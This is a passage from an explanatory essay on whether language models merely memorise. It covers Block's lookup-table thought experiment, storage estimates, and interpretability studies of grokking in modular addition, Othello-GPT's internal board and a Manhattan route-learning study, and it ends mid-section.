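2. A large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To keep the replies convincing, they might ask themselves what one particular person would say. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.
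3. The machine holds these strings on tape. When the interrogator types sentence A, it finds all the strings that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, chooses one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is over.

Block also describes a version arranged as a tree, with one reply to each possible remark and a new branch for each thing the interrogator might say next. The tree takes less room because conversations with the same opening share a branch.

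Either version replies sensibly to everything, so it counts as intelligent under the definition, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that any brilliance in his games is theirs.

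### What the thought experiment proves

Block's machine is a counterexample to the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, because it has that capacity but lacks intelligence. A definition has to hold in every possible case, so the counterexample works even though nobody could build the machine. Behaviour alone therefore does not settle whether a system is intelligent.

Block's argument rules out only one kind of processing as intelligent. He admits that he cannot say exactly what "richness" this processing lacks, although he suspects that the answer involves abstract principles of learning and problem-solving. The argument does not show that any real machine works by looking up whole conversations, that good behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence in the machines we meet, or that an intelligent system must work as people do. Block says it would be crude chauvinism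 to call Martians unintelligent because their psychology differed from ours.

Block also considered the objection that, by his reasoning, any machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. He replied that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to the parents who raised it. Block's verdict on his machine therefore applies to language models only if training amounts to copying other people's replies into a table.

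### Limits of time and space

A similar worry came up in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952), a BBC discussion. In a passage that Proudfoot quotes, Max Newman complained that too much of the argument was about hypothetical machines. He said that a routine for the Manchester computer to analyse every possible game of chess and find the best move would take only an hour or so to write, but thousands of millions of years to produce a result. Turing agreed that time caused all the real technical difficulty. But he said that brains manage such things in a reasonable time, which suggested that the difficulties might be less serious than they looked.

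Newman's routine calculates its moves instead of looking them up as Block's machine does, but anyone who ran it to the end and wrote down the best move in every position would have a lookup table for chess. A player who finds good moves within minutes cannot be examining every possible game, and must have some way of ignoring most of them. Proudfoot takes the exchange as a sign that Turing was concerned with real machines. She therefore adds the words "in the actual world" to the principle she attributes to him, that a computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator. With that addition, Block's machine is not a counterexample, because it could not exist.

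Block himself estimated its size. He took a figure of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation:

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a more careful estimate in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He limited each remark to 500 characters of mostly common words and still found more than 10³⁶⁷ things the judge might type at a single turn. By comparison, he puts the volume of the observable universe at about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a Planck length being vastly smaller than an atomic nucleus. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Stuart Shieber argued from how much information space and time can hold and carry. According to his summary in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*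 (2015), a memorising machine could pass a test lasting a few seconds at most.

These numbers don't refute Block's counterexample, but they suggest a better definition. Perhaps intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without needing resources that grow out of control as the conversation gets longer. Block considered a similar proposal, based on a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. He answered that anyone who adopts it has already accepted his main point, because the definition sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also pointed out that human brains may only delay the runaway growth long enough to get through a normal conversation.

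### Would the table be unintelligent?

McDermott also doubts the almost universally accepted claim that the table would have no intelligence if it existed. He asks where the table would come from. If people composed all the replies, the table would only pass on their messages after a delay, and entering it in Turing's test would be cheating.

McDermott therefore imagines that the table originated differently, from a program written by cognitive scientists that accurately modelled Aunt Bertha's mind. In an hour, the program could pass through only finitely many states. An automatic procedure could work out in advance which state and reply would follow each possible input, and list them all. The list would be Block's tree, although nobody had composed any of the replies. McDermott regards it as an optimised version of the original program that works for a shorter time, and concludes that anyone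 who would attribute beliefs to the program should also attribute them to the table.

A small example shows where Block and McDermott disagree. A program could add two single digits by counting. Someone could run it on all 100 pairs, save the answers in a list and delete the program. The list would still give every correct answer, but without counting. McDermott's conclusion requires that a change which preserves all the answers also preserves the mind. Anyone who shares Block's view will reject that premise, since the work happened once, before anybody asked a question. McDermott claims only that nobody can dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand. Even so, his argument exposes a gap in the familiar reasoning, because someone who knows only that a machine looks up its answers knows little about what went into the table.

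### The memorisation objection today

The best-known recent version of the objection comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?*, a 2021 paper by Bender and her co-authors. Much of the paper is about the costs and risks of increasingly large models. Its most famous passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on probabilities of how they combine.

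The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that this description has two readings. It may describe only the model's task, token prediction, which many methods could perform, or it may describe the method, a random draw from a table of combinations learned in training. Only the second reading supports the memorisation objection.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest treating this second reading as a null hypothesis, a default explanation that stands until evidence overturns it. Psychologists who study animals similarly consider reflexes and simple conditioning before more sophisticated explanations. Millière and Buckner think the evidence does overturn the hypothesis. They argue that language models sometimes repeat their training data but can also blend patterns from it into something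 new.

Tim Maudlin disagrees. In a further comment on Daily Nous, he grants that a complete table would be larger than the visible universe, but calls this beside the point. He says that once we know an unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour, how large such a system has to be is an open question. He thinks language models prove it need not be larger than the universe.

They prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Block's machine also gives no reason to expect that a much smaller system could manage without intelligence. As Block says, the machine is meant to substitute memory for intelligence, so a system with far less memory must make up for the loss in some other way. The lookup table does not strengthen Maudlin's separate reasons for his verdict, which concern how language models came about and how they work.

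### How much fits in a network

Neural networks can memorise. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which researchers labelled training examples at random, so that there was no rule to discover. The networks still learned the labels for millions of examples. Lawsuits against OpenAI, including one by the New York Times, document cases in which language models reproduced substantial portions of copyrighted text word for word. So the dispute is about how much of a model's behaviour is due to memorisation.

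It cannot explain everything, because the training text does not fit. Millière and Buckner report that the largest version of Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and that Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. With 16 binary digits for each parameter, the space available for each token of training text is

(70 × 10⁹ × 16) ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 0.56 binary digits.

One bit can record a choice between two alternatives, and a text could usually continue in many more than two ways. Even if the network used every bit of every parameter to store text, it could keep only part of the text word for word. It needs to store a passage only once, even if the passage occurs thousands of times in the data, so it may keep a famous speech intact but not most web pages.

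The writer Ted Chiang drew on this fact in 2023 when he compared ChatGPT to a "blurry JPEG", a compressed image of the web that has lost its fine detail. Yetman agrees that language models compress their data, because the best predictor of a text is also its best compressor. But there is more than one way to compress data. Someone could shrink a file of ten million correct sums by keeping only a rough version of each answer, or by deleting the answers and keeping the rule for addition, which would restore them exactly. So compression does not show that a model has failed to find the rules behind its training data.

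### Adding ten-digit numbers

Addition is a good subject for a test of the memorisation objection, because the number of possible questions is easy to count. There are 9 × 10⁹ ten-digit numbers, and therefore

(9 × 10⁹)² ≈ 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, or roughly 10²⁰.

Each answer takes up to 35 binary digits to write down. A network with 10¹² parameters can hold 1.6 × 10¹³ binary digits, enough for about 460 billion answers. That covers about one pair in 180 million, even if the network stores nothing else, such as grammar or facts. Using one entry for both *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* would only double that share.

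The training data could not have supplied the answers either. Even if each of Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens had been a complete sum, the data would have covered only about one pair in 40 million. A tester who draws pairs at random will therefore almost always ask something new, and doesn't need to search the training data to check.

The argument applies only to sums that the network does by itself, not to those a chatbot passes to a calculator program. Language models have often struggled with long sums, and Millière and Buckner attribute much of the trouble to the way software divides numbers into tokens. GPT-3, for example, received 940 as a single token but 941 as two, "9" and "41", so the digits did not line up in columns. However, even a low score can rule out a complete table. A blind guess would be right about once in ten billion tries at best. A network that correctly added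 just one random pair in a hundred would do far better than stored sums and guesses would allow.

Yetman uses the same reasoning for subjects that are harder to count. A multiplication table that ends at 12 × 12 cannot give the answer to 13 × 12, so success on unfamiliar inputs is evidence against a table. He cites a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed a language model sixty numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the researchers had scrambled the pairs. They also rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the colours kept their positions relative to one another. The model scored 36 per cent. Familiar pairs of codes and names would not have helped with the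 rotated colours, so the model must have used the relations between them. It still missed most of the answers, although the strict scoring would have marked "wine" wrong where the expected answer was "dark red".

### Fragments and shortcuts

A network that cannot hold a complete table may still rely on many small ones and rules of thumb for combining them. Block suggested that a hybrid of a few conversation trees and "a bag of tricks" might do as well in Turing's test as most people. McDermott replied that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". An exhaustive table needs separate branches for a judge who gives his name as Pradeep, Fred or Michio. A program that saves the name and repeats it on request needs only one. This saves a great deal of space, but it is also a small part of what people do when they remember a name. McDermott thought that no list of such tricks would shrink the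 table enough unless the programmers solved the hard problems of language in the process.

Some critics say that language models retrieve their answers approximately, by matching a new input to the most similar stored one. Yetman illustrates this with a translator that has learned the French for "cat" and "kitten" and compares words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. "Kitty" is new to it, but the word shares three pairs with "kitten" (*ki*, *it* and *tt*), so the translator correctly gives *chaton*. Yetman argues that the stored patterns are themselves representations of the input, so approximate retrieval is not an alternative to his view that language models use representations. He may be right, but a system can represent its input without understanding the subject. The same translator would also give *chaton* for "kitchen", which shares three pairs with "kitten" too (*ki*, *it* and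 *en*).

Shortcuts in addition can be much harder to notice. Imagine a network that has stored the 100 sums of two single digits and applies them column by column. If it ignores carrying altogether, it will get about one random pair of ten-digit numbers in 200 right. If it carries a one whenever the column immediately to the right adds up to ten or more, but never considers columns further away, it will be right about two-thirds of the time. If it looks two columns to the right, its score rises to about 96 per cent. Yet it will fail whenever a carry has to travel further, as in

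5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,445 = 10,000,000,000,

where the two fives in the last column start a carry that runs through all the others. The network would answer 9,999,999,000.

The method taught at school also relies on memorised sums of single digits. Unlike the shortcut, it passes each carry along as far as necessary, so it is correct for numbers of any length. Whether a network has a general method likewise depends on how it combines its stored fragments, so finding those fragments is not enough to show that it lacks one.

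Counting stored items cannot distinguish the shortcut from the school method, because each needs a few hundred at most and would fit easily into a very small network. A tester who suspected this shortcut could catch it by asking for sums with long carries. But a network might use another shortcut that the tester had not thought of, and a good score on random pairs would not reveal it. To find out which procedure a network uses, researchers have to examine its internal computations. Addition suits this work too, because they know exactly what a correct method has to do and can compare the network's computations with that.

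## A small network that went from memorising sums to calculating them

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. A film that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the hours begin again after 12. In general, one adds two numbers, divides the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeps the remainder. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 100 + 50 = 37.

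The complete table of such sums is small, so researchers can train a network on part of it and test the network on the rest. They have done this with small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and have worked out the procedure that one of these networks uses.

### Late success on unseen sums

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of this kind, a task they compare to solving a Sudoku. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol without digits, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

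Their most striking example was division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. The network got nearly all the training examples right in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and was nearly perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late success grokking, the novelist Robert Heinlein's word for deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

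Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied the same effect in addition modulo 113. They trained a network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums, or about 3,830. The network soon got all of these right, while its accuracy on the other 70 per cent stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

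The network could easily have stored the whole table. It has about 227,000 parameters, and *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-family language models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the network could store about 817,000 bits. The table needs at most seven bits per answer, or about 89,000 bits, so it would fit nine times over. The storage argument that rules out a complete table for ten-digit sums therefore doesn't rule one out for this network.

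The training data did not contain the other 70 per cent of the answers. A network that had only stored its examples could have answered 50 + 100 from a stored 100 + 50, but this would have covered only about 30 per cent of the unseen sums. The network needed some kind of rule to get nearly all of them right.

### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues examined the network's parameters and internal activity and concluded that it adds numbers by turning them into angles. The procedure has four steps:

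1. The network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, fixes how far round the circle each step from one number to the next goes.
2. It adds the angles of the two numbers by means of two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*
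   sin(*wa* + *wb*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.
4. It does this on five circles with different frequencies, adds up the scores and chooses the answer with the highest total.

A 12-hour clock makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Each hour covers 30°, so to add 10 and 3 one starts with the angles 300° and 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give

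cos(sum) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87
sin(sum) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The angle with this cosine and sine is 30°, which is one o'clock. The score for each possible answer is the cosine of its angular distance from 30°. One o'clock scores 1, but its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87, so a small error could tip the choice to a wrong answer. A second clock on which each hour covers 150° solves this problem, because it puts neighbouring hours far apart:

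| Possible answer | First clock | Second clock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 12 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by a full point. The network needs this help even more, because on a single circle with 113 numbers in order, the right answer would score 1 and its immediate neighbours 0.998. The network's five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its immediate neighbours about −2.

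### Evidence that the network uses the procedure

A formula can fit a network's behaviour without describing how the network produces it, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the procedure in several places. The part of the network that first represents the numbers uses only six of the 56 possible frequencies significantly, and later parts use five of those six. In the middle of the network, 433 of the 512 neurons follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The sum of five cosines that the procedure predicts accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores across all 12,769 sums and all 113 possible answers.

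They then replaced the activity of the 433 neurons with the values that the formulas gave. The network's accuracy did not change, and its loss, the measure of its errors, rose by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly. Keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent, so the rest of the activity had been slightly harmful. Finally, they blocked the ten directions in the neurons' activity (one cosine and one sine for each frequency) from which the network computes its answer. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the ln 113 ≈ 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

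The hypothesis had predicted both which small part of the activity the network needed and that it could do without the rest.

### From the table to the rule

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back over the training run and separate memorising from calculating. They used two measures. For the *excluded loss*, they removed the key frequencies and tested the network on its training sums, to find out how well it did without the circular procedure. For the *restricted loss*, they kept only the key frequencies, to find out how well the circular procedure did alone. The two measures divide the training into three phases:

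| Epochs | Accuracy on unseen sums | Without the key frequencies | With only the key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400: memorisation | Low | Improves | Poor |
| 1,400–9,400: circuit formation | Still low | Gets worse | Begins to improve |
| 9,400–14,000: cleanup | Rises to nearly 100 per cent | Levels off | Keeps improving |

In the second phase, the network still got the training sums right and most of the others wrong, but it relied more and more on the circular procedure for sums it had already memorised. A test score can fail to reveal a general procedure as well as a shortcut. Anyone who judged the network by its score would have concluded that it was still only memorising, although the general procedure was already taking shape.

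Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common technique that slightly shrinks the parameters at every training step, so that they stay large only if they help fit the data. The circular procedure gives the right answers with smaller parameters than the memorised table, so weight decay favours the procedure and eventually removes the table. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar technique. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their example of division modulo 97, so weight decay cannot be the only possible cause.

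The long delay is not essential either. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, the network improved on old and new sums together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, the standard statistical method for fitting a straight line to data. Few people would say that a fitted line understands anything, so late success on new cases is weak evidence of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz say that grokking is hard to explain if networks are mere collections of surface statistics, but what researchers found inside the network supports their position much better than the accuracy curve does.

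### What the network shows about the objections

The hidden-process objection applied to networks of this kind in 2022, when nobody could explain how they got their answers. A year later, Nanda and colleagues could, which shows that the opacity had come from the limits of what observers knew.

The learning process remains partly opaque, even though the finished procedure is not. Nanda and colleagues can describe its three phases afterwards, but they have no general method for predicting when a network will switch from memorising to calculating. Stein and Raidl list this kind of switch, known as grokking, among the training phenomena that researchers have had to work hard to explain.

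The memorisation objection was true of this network at epoch 1,400 but false at epoch 14,000. The number of parameters and the training data were the same throughout, so a critic could not have used either to tell whether the objection held. Another network, which Power and colleagues trained on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, only memorised its examples within the time they allowed, even with 95 per cent of the table as training data.

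The known-mechanism objection, which appeals to token prediction, is weaker. This network predicted the token after "*a b* =" throughout training, both when it relied on a memorised table of sums and when it used a rule to calculate them. Token prediction therefore cannot explain why the network failed on new sums for so long and then succeeded.

### Calculating without understanding addition

A critic can accept all this and still say that the network calculates without understanding, as a pocket calculator does. Nobody designed the network's procedure, unlike the calculator's, but a procedure's origin does not settle whether the thing that follows it understands the subject.

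The critic's best evidence is how little information about addition the network had. Power and colleagues point out that, for a network that receives only arbitrary symbols, addition modulo *p* − 1 is the same task as multiplication modulo a prime *p*, leaving out zero. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 3 are equal to 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ modulo 5. Multiplying 4 by 3 gives 12, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Adding their exponents, 2 and 3, gives 5, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and 2¹ is again 2. If someone relabelled the symbols accordingly, the network would have no way to distinguish the two tasks.

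The network has learned a pattern that addition and multiplication share, so it would be misleading to say that it understands addition, if this includes knowing that addition involves combining quantities. It has a good claim to understand the pattern by Beckmann and Queloz's standard, since one procedure connects all 12,769 entries, including the new cases, but it understands nothing by a stricter standard that requires connections to counting, money or other arithmetic. Further study of its neurons would not settle which standard to use.

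The task also made the research easier because mathematicians already knew how to add on a circle, so Nanda and colleagues could recognise the method when they came across sines and cosines. They caution that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that their two measures apply only to small networks on this task. Few of the tasks that language models perform have a known mathematical solution that researchers could look for.

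### Different networks, different procedures

Even for this task, researchers who know how one network works can't assume that the next one works the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many networks on addition modulo 59. Some used the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the Clock. Others used a procedure the paper calls the Pizza, which also puts the two numbers on a circle but then takes the point halfway between them and works out which slice of the circle that point lies in.

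On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies in the direction 15°. Doubling this gives 30°, or one o'clock. The Pizza is weak on opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, because the point halfway between them is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. When Zhong and colleagues tested for this by leaving a Pizza network only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and it failed completely at particular distances between the two numbers. With three circles its accuracy recovered to 91 per cent, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A Clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance in this way.

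Which procedure a network learned depended on its width and on how much it could use attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Many networks used neither procedure. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that got every withheld sum right arranged the numbers in circles, and among deeper networks 6 to 12 per cent did. Zhong and colleagues left for later study how the other networks reached their correct answers.

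McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one method. They compare it to an ancient result about remainders. Every number from 0 to 90 has its own pair of remainders after division by 7 and by 13, so the only one that leaves 3 and 10 is 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a widely spaced set, and only one number belongs to both sets. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors in this way, but each frequency in the network still favours a spread-out set of possible answers, and the right answer is the one they all favour.

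McCracken and colleagues tested this description on transformers and simpler networks with up to four layers and found that it fitted both the Clock and the Pizza. The two teams' findings are compatible, because whether two procedures count as the same depends on how much detail one includes. Two computer programs, for example, can carry out the same search but store their lists differently.

### Several explanations of one network

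A harder problem arises when incompatible explanations fit the *same* network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this with networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This function can be built from simpler ones in more than one way, either by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking for each of the two acceptable cases separately.

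Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits that could give every right answer without the rest of the network, and found 85. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to assign every neuron a logical role consistent with its activity. They also started from a candidate algorithm and looked for a place in the network where interventions had the effects it predicted. Two different algorithms passed this test perfectly, each in several places. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, although training a network on several functions at once reduced the number.

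This is a serious reason not to say that researchers have found *the* procedure in a network because one circuit passes the usual tests. Méloux and colleagues note that the problem matters less to someone who only wants explanations for predicting and controlling behaviour. They also acknowledge that their networks are very unlike language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at larger scales should show why.

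Even if a circuit can be described in more than one way, there is still good evidence that Nanda and colleagues' network stopped relying on a memorised table. Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, and all four were in the training data, so knowing the table was the same as knowing the rule. In modular addition, the network got nearly 9,000 sums right that were not in its training data, and its success depended on a few frequencies that a memorised table would not need. Another team might describe the circuit differently, as McCracken and colleagues did, but any adequate description has to explain how the network got the unseen sums right.

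### Language models in ordinary training

Language models train differently from these small networks. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same 3,830 sums thousands of times, whereas a language model usually trains on most of its text only once. A language model is also far too small to store all that text.

Morris and colleagues think this shortage matters. They trained hundreds of language models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised until their capacity was full. With more data, they memorised less about particular examples and began to generalise, a change that Morris and colleagues also call grokking. But the cause must differ from the one in the small adding network, which stopped memorising even though it had plenty of room for the whole table.

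The 2026 paper *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* describes the transition as a competition between two timescales, one for memorising and one for generalising. Power and colleagues' results fit this description. When they gave a network fewer examples, it generally memorised them sooner but took much longer to generalise. For one operation, when the examples covered about a quarter of the table, each further percentage point they removed increased the time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent.

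The most direct study of a full-sized language model is *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* by Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), who examined ten saved stages from the training of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model consists of many parts called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. They counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed low, and they measured generalisation by scores on tests of mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. Different groups of texts reached a low loss at different times, and scores on related test questions improved later, with longer delays for harder material, so there was no single moment of grokking. Meanwhile, the routes that different texts took through the experts became more alike, which Li and colleagues interpret as a shift from treating each text separately to using shared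 methods.

This evidence is suggestive, but much weaker than the evidence from modular addition. A low loss does not mean that the model has stored a text. Li and colleagues note that the loss can settle before the model has reached some of the text, which can only be because the model is combining what it learned elsewhere. They also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly for good, so some of the sudden improvement within each group comes from the grouping itself. They tracked the routes through the experts but did not identify a rule or test whether removing it lowered the scores.

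In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it may widen as models grow. There is good evidence that language models in ordinary training do more than store their data, but nobody has yet traced one's change from memorising answers to calculating them with a rule in the detail that Nanda and colleagues achieved for a small network and its 12,769 sums.

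## Networks trained on Othello moves and Manhattan routes

Every move in a chess game changes the board, just as every turn changes a taxi's location. Someone who predicts the next move or turn well may be keeping track of the board or the taxi, or may have learned only which moves or turns tend to follow others. Researchers use the term "world model" for an internal representation of the situation and the ways it can change.

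If predicting a sequence well required a world model, good predictions would prove that a network has one. The hidden-process objection, that good answers can come from many processes and we cannot see which one is at work, would then be much weaker. Researchers have tested whether good prediction requires a world model, using networks trained from scratch on small worlds whose rules are fully known.

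### Recovering the Othello board

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal depends on the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move.

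In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue games. It received each game as a list of squares, each represented by an arbitrary token. Nothing in the input showed that there was a board, that C4 lies next to B4 or that discs change colour. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's first choice was illegal in 0.01 per cent of cases, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

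To test whether the network had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. The new network still made illegal moves in only 0.02 per cent of cases when tested on sequences it could not have memorised.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's internal activity. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activities, misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer of the network. Probes with an extra layer, which can detect combinations of activities, misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the network's best layer. On a network with random parameters, these stronger probes misclassified a quarter of the squares, so their accuracy on the trained network depended on what it had learned.

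Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information in its predictions by editing the internal board. They adjusted the network's activity until the probe's reading of a single square changed, for instance from white to black, and compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. They repeated the test with boards that no legal game could produce, for which the network cannot have memorised the legal moves. The average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

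Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear representation. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. A linear probe for colour fails because it would have to reverse its reading every turn, which it cannot do. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

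Editing the board also became simpler. Adding the direction for "mine" to the network's activity changed the owner of a disc, and the predicted moves then fitted the new board with an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. Earlier linear probes had failed because they tested for colour instead of ownership, which is a good reason not to treat one failed search as proof that a network lacks a representation.

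### Many local rules

A person can keep track of an Othello board with one general procedure, looking along every line from the new disc and turning over any discs it traps. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 research report, proposed that the network instead works out the state of the board from many independent rules, each confined to a small area. According to the report, these rules are probably all the network has, although it might also have a general algorithm.

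*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, which a single neuron carries out. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is crude because it applies even when the discs on B4 and C4 could not have been trapped, so other parts of the network have to correct the result. It also does nothing for the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

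Singh and colleagues then searched for rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. In the layer where the rules were clearest, the trees predicted activity well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They also switched off the neurons that seemed to detect one particular line of discs that makes a move legal. The move's probability fell about twice as much when that line made it legal as when a different line did. But the move usually kept much of its probability, so the rules must be only part of how the network recognises legal moves.

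An Othello move is legal if, in some direction, a row of one to six opposing discs is followed by one of the player's own. There are only 960 such rows across the 60 playable squares, so a network with thousands of neurons could have a separate detector for each. A complete set of detectors would give the right answer in every position, including those from games nobody has ever played. Such a set is very different from a store of games, although it is also not the single rule in the rulebook.

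The network may rely on many partial rules because its architecture allows few alternatives. A person updates the board after each move and starts from that board on the next. A transformer passes each move through a fixed series of layers, and at move 21 the early layers have no access to the finished board that the late layers computed at move 20. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board step by step would take as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. One commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* thought that combining partial rules might be close to the best that such a network can do.

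The network also does not always compute the full board before predicting a move. For positions in the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, because an empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions as expected in late positions, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler cues at once.

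The internal board is good evidence of state-of-the-world understanding by Beckmann and Queloz's standard, since the network keeps and uses a record of a changing situation. The evidence is weaker for principled understanding, which requires grasping the rule that unites the separate facts. The network's predictions fit a single rule, but the parts researchers have identified treat each region of the board separately.

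### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that the usual tests make world models look better than they are. A system that allowed exactly the legal next steps after every possible sequence would have fully captured the rules of its world, but being nearly right is much weaker evidence of this. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs, played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, still makes legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

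They therefore looked for a harder test and tried it on taxi journeys. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each direction of travel separately. They trained transformers on journeys, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with distances slightly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

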